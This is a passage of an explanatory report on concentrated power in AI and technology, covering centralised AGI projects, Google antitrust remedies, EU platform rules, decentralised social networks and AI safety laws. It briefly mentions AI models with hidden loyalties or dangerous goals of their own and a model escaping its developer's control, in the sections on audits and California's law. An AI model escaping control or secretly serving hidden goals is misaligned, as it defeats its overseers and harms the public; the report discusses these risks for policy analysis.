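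The 18% also covers outcomes short of extreme power concentration. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation broadly, as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and so increasing inequality. They counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Amazon planned to invest more than $100 billion in 2025, so an expert could expect losses on that scale without expecting anyone to take over the world. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

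The study found that concern about concentrated power is common among people who work on AI. The same experts were almost as worried about competition, which creates a dilemma because one way to reduce competition is to leave AI development to fewer organizations.

### The case for fewer developers

Many people who fear advanced AI think there are already too many leading developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a careful developer risks losing to a reckless one. A developer without rivals could spend an extra year on testing with no loss except the delay.

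A larger number of developers also makes it more likely that one of them will make a terrible mistake. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release. With one developer, the chance of a dangerous release is 10%. With four who judge independently, it is about 34%:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

The least cautious developer decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

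The case is particularly strong for biology. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both, but could do less to speed up vaccination. If a model could help an amateur make a deadly virus, the world would be safer with that model secured in one place than copied onto thousands of computers. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or switch it off, but once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

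A single project might also be easier to supervise and protect, because inspectors could get to know one laboratory thoroughly and a government could defend it against foreign spies better than a company could. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The paper also describes seven safety features that a government-run project could adopt.

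*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and a group of governments led by the United States. The partnership would start alongside private developers and, if it went well, eventually absorb them. According to the paper, it would offer better security and more legitimacy than companies can, but would have the drawback of reducing the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

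### Would one project be safer?

Merging all the American developers would not end the race with China. China might speed up in response. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought essay, suggests that China might even try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merged project as a way to beat China, pausing it would also be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead. A single project would probably be more difficult to steal from, but spies would try harder because they would have more to gain.

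A single project also has nobody to catch its mistakes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that too much centralisation creates single points of failure, like the one behind November's Microsoft outage. The 10% chance of a bad decision might rise without rival laboratories to publish contrary results or hire away worried employees.

Having more AI projects raises the chance that at least one leader wants to seize power, an example of the unilateralist's curse, but it also means that such a leader would face rivals. If each project has a 5% chance of having such a leader, the chance that at least one of four projects does is about 19%. An ambitious leader among the four would face three rivals with similar AI, while the leader of a single project would face none. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that compares a dominant AI project to Tolkien's ring of power, argues that having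 several projects could remove much of the concern.

Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising AI development in a single project would be bad overall because it would add to the risk from concentrated power, but it considers the question very unclear. It would rather improve whatever arrangement emerges than push for a single project.

Governments may also be able to reduce the danger from racing by applying the same safety rules to all developers, without reducing their number. The experts in the Delphi study thought practical precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. They may have imagined different precautions, so the comparison is rough. Some measures would help with both problems. For instance, an audit for hidden loyalties could also find an AI system with dangerous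 goals of its own.

The case for open-weight models is weaker for some abilities than for others. Chan and colleagues say the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, because a group cannot easily dominate people who have similar tools. They also think defence might keep pace with attack in mainly digital areas such as hacking, where AI can speed up both. Neither point does much to justify publishing models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A government could restrict those models and still let people download ones that write software or check officials' claims.

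### When the state holds the power

Some critics want the government to take control of AI away from companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a technology he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution has brought similar calls for political control in the name of safety.

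One clear advantage of public ownership is that voters can remove a government but not a company's founders. But a state already has an army, police and prisons, which a company would have to capture or build. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, a government that also owned the best AI would be closer to extreme power concentration than any company is. 80,000 Hours accepts that stronger government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials.

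Even limited powers over AI carry some of this danger. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow automated research, but warn that a badly designed law could let officials hold back every company except one they favour. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic "a warning shot".

Governments could spread control of AI within the state as well as among companies. A legislature and independent auditors could have the same systems as the president, so that no office could use better AI to evade oversight. Chan and colleagues would also give citizens' groups timely access to AI that could help them detect and challenge unlawful uses, and 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. This last proposal addresses a problem that American elections cannot solve, since most of the people an American AI project could disempower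 cannot vote in the United States.

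## What have attempts to limit this power achieved?

Most plans for dividing control of AI have not been put into practice, but courts and lawmakers have spent years trying to limit the platforms. A fair test of their efforts is what users, sellers and publishers can do now that they couldn't do before. American courts have changed little so far, partly because appeals are slow. European law has changed many products but has not yet weakened the largest firms' dominance of their markets.

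### The search remedy of September 2025

After Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, the Justice Department asked him for a structural remedy, a court order that changes what a firm owns. It wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and perhaps, later, its Android operating system. It also wanted a ban on paying to be the default search engine, and screens where people would choose a search engine.

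In September 2025 Mehta refused all of this and imposed behavioural remedies, which govern a firm's conduct without changing its ownership. Google can still pay Apple and others for default placement, but it can't demand exclusivity. It must share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualifying rivals, and supply them with search results and text ads. Mehta later limited default contracts to one year, to give rivals a regular chance to outbid Google.

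Mehta thought a Chrome sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to PCMag's *Google Gets to Keep Chrome, Must Share Some Search Index Data*, and that AI products might erode Google's dominance anyway. He refused to ban the payments partly because a ban would hurt the companies that receive them. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) counters that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage fine. That is surely true of Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, but less true of Mozilla, which makes the rival Firefox browser and gets most of its income from Google.

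*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, suggests that the payments matter more than the choice screens. Requiring American Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when Google users were paid to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people whose default was changed to Bing never changed it back. The researchers also estimated that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly, which suggests that the data-sharing order may do little, though a smaller rival might gain more than Microsoft would.

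Both sides have appealed. The federal government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they argue, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned. The two sides are also still arguing over how to carry out the existing order. In October 2026 Google complained that enforcers were demanding measures Mehta had never imagined (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

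### The advertising remedy of September 2026

The government had a more direct case for a breakup in advertising technology, because Google had illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its ad exchange, AdX. The Justice Department asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to order Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code that DFP uses to pick the winning ad. If competition had not returned after three years, Google would also have had to sell the rest of DFP.

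On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three proposals in a two-page order and accepted most of the behavioural remedies the two sides had suggested, with changes of her own (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She released her reasons two weeks later.

The Department of Justice (2026) calls the result "substantial relief". Google's ad exchange, AdX, must send live bids to rival ad servers, so a newspaper should be able to leave Google's ad server, DFP, without losing Google's advertisers. Both AdX and DFP must also work with Prebid, open-source software for running ad auctions. According to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), publishers will regain the right to set different minimum prices for different bidders, which Google took away in 2019.

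Google is not allowed to bring back "last look", an arrangement that let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. If a rival exchange offered $2 for an ad space, AdX could win with $2.01, even if its own customer would have paid $3. In a blind auction, the publisher might have earned almost a dollar more.

Brinkema had doubted throughout the hearings that a breakup was workable. The trade publication Digiday reported that she saw no credible buyer for AdX, since an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. The market was also changing quickly, and Google would probably have kept AdX for years while it appealed, whereas conduct rules could start sooner. She also worried about small publishers, who use DFP for free.

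The Department of Justice had argued in its brief that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own financial interest and would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". Its lawyers warned that Google could change its algorithms without anyone detecting it, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google replied that the only real reason for a breakup was distrust that it would obey, and that a failed breakup could threaten the survival of smaller businesses such as WikiHow.

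Apple's record gives some reason for distrust. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to let app developers tell customers about ways to pay outside the App Store. When the order took effect in 2024, Apple charged developers up to 27% on those outside purchases, just under its usual 30%. She found the company in contempt in April 2025. An appeals court later upheld that finding but thought Apple might be entitled to charge some fee. Conduct rules can work, but this one took four years and a second round of litigation.

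### Too weak, or too harsh on a good product?

Critics think both judges let Google keep what it had gained by breaking the law. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, Lisa Macpherson (2026) of the advocacy group Public Knowledge expects Google's control of advertising technology to continue, along with the damage to privacy and news. Vaheesan points out that the Supreme Court has called forced sales the most effective antitrust remedy and does not accept hardship to the defendant as a reason to withhold effective relief. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) considers the two Google rulings together and concludes that the second changes very little.

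Alphabet's share price rose by 45% in the year after the search remedy, ABC News reported. Enthusiasm for AI explains some of the rise, so it is a poor measure of the remedy's effect, but investors do not seem to think the company has suffered a serious loss of power.

The libertarian magazine Reason defends Brinkema's refusal, arguing that Google won its share with the best product and that a forced sale might hand AdX to an owner less able to invest in it. That could raise costs and worsen service for publishers and advertisers. The worry about the buyer is sound, but the claim about the best product fits search better than advertising, since Brinkema had found that publishers used DFP because Google controlled access to AdX, not because they thought DFP was better.

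So far publishers have gained nothing they can use. In early October the Justice Department wanted Google to open AdX, its ad exchange, within six months, and Google wanted 12. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait 24 months or longer (Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Google is also fighting the verdict, and the Justice Department may still appeal the court's refusal to order a breakup (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

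Lawsuits for damages may cost Google more than the remedy does. In a New York case, Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of other publishers are relying on the government's victory, and in October they opposed Google's request to pause the trial (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). The advertising companies Index Exchange and Teads have also sued. Damages would compensate some of the businesses that Google overcharged, but would not change who runs the exchange.

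American enforcers have lost all three of their attempts to break up a large technology firm, including the suit against Meta, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple still face trial. The Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pressing them to buy its delivery services. The Justice Department accuses Apple of making it hard to leave the iPhone, for instance by limiting how well other companies' messaging apps and watches work with it.

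### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids part of this delay by setting rules in advance. Once the European Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper, the duties apply without the Commission having to prove a monopoly in court. The main duties took effect in March 2024. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals', and they need people's consent to combine their data across services. They must let business customers offer better prices elsewhere, let people move their data out, and allow other app stores onto their phones. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

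The fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about half a day of its revenue, for stopping developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting personalised ads and paying a subscription.

Older competition law has produced larger penalties. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over much the same advertising practices as in Brinkema's case. The fine equals about three days of Google's ad sales, which are nearly $400 billion a year. Google offered the Commission conduct rules similar to those Brinkema later ordered, and it is trying to have the fine annulled. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has indicated that Google may have to sell part of its advertising business, so the Commission could still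 attempt the breakup that Brinkema refused to order.

The changes to products matter more than the money. Meta promised to give Europeans a free version with less personalised ads from January 2026, close to what Germany's competition authority had sought from Facebook years earlier. iPhone owners in the EU can install apps from stores other than Apple's, but Apple attached new fees and conditions to those apps. Setapp Mobile, one of the first alternative stores, announced in early 2026 that it would close, blaming Apple's complicated and changing terms.

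People setting up a phone in the EU now also see a list of browsers to choose from. Small browser makers reported large gains. Aloha, based in Cyprus, said its EU users had increased by 250% within a month, and Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones had roughly doubled in Germany and France. These companies had an incentive to publicise good figures, and they started with few users. A browser that grows from 0.5% to 1% of users has doubled but taken very little from Chrome and Safari, which still dominate European phones.

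Choice screens seem to work better where people already know a good alternative. When Russia's competition authority made Google offer a choice screen in 2017, many Android users chose Yandex, a Russian search engine they knew well. Most Europeans don't have a familiar alternative like that.

The act has also had drawbacks. Apple has withheld some features from Europeans, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and blames the duty to open its systems to rivals. Google says its changes to search results cut free clicks to hotels and airlines by up to 30%, as travellers went to booking sites instead. If so, a rule intended to restrain one gatekeeper sent business to others, including Booking, which the Commission has since designated a gatekeeper too.

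### Content rules and researchers' data

The Digital Services Act deals with what platforms show people. Besides giving users the rights to reasons and appeals, it puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to elections, children and fundamental rights, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit each year. They must also explain the main settings of their feeds in plain language and offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user.

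Attempts to limit this power have produced a few clear results. For example, in 2024 TikTok began giving people in France and Spain vouchers for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings, and within about four months TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme throughout the EU.

The right to a different feed has been less useful, because platforms control how easily users can keep that feed. Facebook and Instagram switched users back to the profiled feed after they had opted out. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect users' choice. Most users will still keep the default, as most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had.

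Researchers had been losing access to data before the act took effect. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists used to see which posts were spreading. Article 40 of the act requires platforms to let qualifying researchers collect public information. Since October 2025, researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator, which checks their independence, purpose and security before ordering the platform to supply it.

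Platforms have resisted the EU's Digital Services Act. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers and misleading users with its blue checkmarks. X has challenged the fine. Later that month the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the act. European officials now have to weigh a diplomatic dispute with Washington when they enforce the act against an American firm.

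Researchers with internal data could answer questions that outsiders cannot, such as whether X quietly boosted one party's posts before an election. Bekavac and Mayer note that the act neither mentions nor excludes source code, so a vetted researcher might obtain the weights that X left out of its public release. Only one of the 176 studies in a 2025 review of algorithm audits had examined source code directly. The right to data access also covers only risks in the EU, so a researcher studying a feed's effect on American voters would still need the platform's goodwill or, like Gauthier and colleagues, an experiment that did not depend on it.

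### Can people leave without losing their friends?

Data portability lets people take their posts and photographs to another service, but not their connections to friends. Interoperability would let them stay in touch with friends on the old service, as people with different phone companies can call each other.

The earlier model of lock-in can show how much this might matter. Suppose a user who moves can still enjoy a share m of the benefit of their old contacts. Moving alone then makes sense if

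q₁ − q₀ > b(1 − m) + s.

In the earlier example, where b = 50, s = 5 and the rival's quality is 20, nobody left alone until the incumbent's quality fell below −35. If interoperability preserves 80% of the benefit, the right-hand side falls from 55 to 15:

50 × (1 − 0.8) + 5 = 15

People would then leave once quality fell below 5. An owner would have far less room to make the service worse.

The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services that ask. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, which few people had heard of. Signal and Threema, the obvious candidates, had declined because they thought connecting would weaken their users' privacy. The law lets smaller services connect but does not require them to, so a WhatsApp user who wants to move to Signal is no better off.

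### Mastodon and Bluesky

Two social networks offer a fuller test. Mastodon, which the German programmer Eugen Rochko launched in 2016, consists of thousands of servers with different owners and rules. Someone on a university's server can follow someone on a hobbyist's. Users can also move to another server and keep their followers, though not their old posts. Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, separates account storage from feeds and moderation services, so people can choose among tens of thousands of feeds made by other users.

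Neither Mastodon nor Bluesky has come close to replacing X. Mastodon peaked at about 2.5 million monthly users after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, and had fewer than a million by 2025. Bluesky grew faster, especially after the 2024 US election, and reported about 41 million accounts at the end of 2025, but many of those are inactive. "Starter packs", lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow with one click, helped Bluesky grow. They let a whole circle of journalists or scientists move together, which, according to the model, is what people need.

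Control of Mastodon and Bluesky is less dispersed than their designs allow. In *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), Haris Bin Zia and colleagues tracked 136,009 people who moved from Twitter and found that about 96% joined the largest quarter of Mastodon's servers. The company behind Bluesky hosts almost all of its accounts and runs the main app. Users' ability to move elsewhere may deter the company from mistreating them, but so few have moved that nobody knows how well a mass departure would work.

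In April 2025, Bluesky hid dozens of accounts from people in Turkey at the Turkish government's request. It hid them through its own app, so people in Turkey could still see the accounts through some apps made by others. They would not have had this option on a conventional platform. But most people use the official app, and a government could also pressure the developers of the other apps.

The same openness makes moderation harder. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, most other servers blocked it. Gab stayed online but lost contact with their users, a milder outcome than Parler's later removal from its hosting service. Child abuse material needs a stronger response than blocking, and volunteers often lack the tools for it. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined about 325,000 posts on Mastodon and similar services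 over two days and found 112 matches with known abuse images. Bluesky has paid staff and can act centrally, but its workload rose from about 6.5 million user reports in 2024 to almost 10 million in 2025.

These networks have given people an alternative to the large platforms and shown that such services can work for millions of people. Mastodon's founder, Rochko, also gave up control, stepping down as chief executive in November 2025 and beginning to transfer his ownership of the trademark to a non-profit. But the networks have put little visible pressure on the large platforms, which do not have to connect with them.

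### Publicly funded computers and models

Governments can try to fund alternatives to large firms' AI resources. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 and has since given hundreds of research teams access to computers, models and data. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully in 2025, and the EU is building "AI factories" around its public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups.

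Public computing lets some researchers work without asking a company for credits, so they can study subjects that the company would rather they left alone. But Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google covers up to a million chips of a different type. The ratio of roughly 180 to one is therefore only a rough guide, but the gap is large enough to rule out building a leading model on Isambard-AI. Public projects also buy from the same suppliers as everyone else, and the American pilot relies partly on computing time donated by Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies.

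In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an AI model they had trained on public supercomputers. They published its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data, which lets anyone examine how they made it. Other developers seldom publish that much. A Swiss school or court could use Apertus for simple work without depending on an American company. But it was well behind the best commercial models at release, and it does not challenge the leading developers where their models are strongest.

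### Legal duties for AI developers

Lawmakers have focused on making AI developers manage safety risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In December 2025, New York passed a law similar to California's that gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

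These laws could reduce the risk of a dangerous release, but they do much less about who controls AI. The following table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Outsiders learn of some dangers and can compare developers | Small, unless developers must also disclose whom a model favours |
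| Outside audits | Auditors may catch risks that managers missed | Potentially large if auditors look for hidden loyalties and secret internal use |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report dangers | Large in principle, since a secret plan needs silent staff |
| Wide access to strong models | May increase misuse | Gives rivals, officials and citizens' groups similar tools |

The California law is far from a law on concentrated power. It defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or property damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chief executive who secretly trained a model to serve his political interests might cause none of that harm until it was too late to stop him. The act does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is useful because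 a developer could keep its most powerful system to itself, but the summaries use the same narrow definition of risk.

The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report dangers to the authorities or to certain people in the company. It does not clearly protect disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, which was central to OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed. A law meant to limit the leaders' power would protect more staff and more kinds of report, including reports about whose interests a model serves.

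Outside audits remain mostly voluntary in the United States, where the White House accord calls on companies to hire auditors but sets no legal penalty for those that don't. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models in many cases. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the act.

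No major law gives people or businesses a right to use the strongest models. A rule against cutting off customers without notice, like the one Amazon accepted for its sellers, would have helped Windsurf when Anthropic withdrew most of its access to Claude. A broader right would be riskier, because a developer must be able to refuse someone who wants help with a virus. Lawmakers would have to separate refusals for safety from refusals that protect the developer's own products, and a developer can easily describe the second kind as the first.

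### Do the rules help large firms?

Rules can strengthen the firms they are meant to restrain, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers over billions of users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018, applies to small firms as well as large ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that just after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. They tended to drop the small ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Google, the largest firm, gained relative to its rivals. The privacy benefit may have justified the increase in concentration.

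Bluesky faced a similar problem in August 2025, when it blocked people in Mississippi because a state law required platforms to check every user's age. Meta could afford the systems needed to comply, but Bluesky said its small team could not.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting smaller firms. The Digital Markets Act applies only to gatekeepers. California's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a start-up that adapts someone else's model is exempt from them. David Sacks's complaint that safety rules amount to regulatory capture is therefore weak against such laws. However, a threshold that suits today's models could cover much smaller developers as computing gets cheaper.

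Exempting small developers does not help larger ones that cannot meet a duty because they release their models' weights. Anthropic can monitor Claude for misuse and withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but Moonshot cannot do either with copies of Kimi that people have downloaded, however much it spends on compliance. A law requiring every developer to withdraw dangerous models would in effect forbid strong open-weight models, leaving closed developers with less competition.
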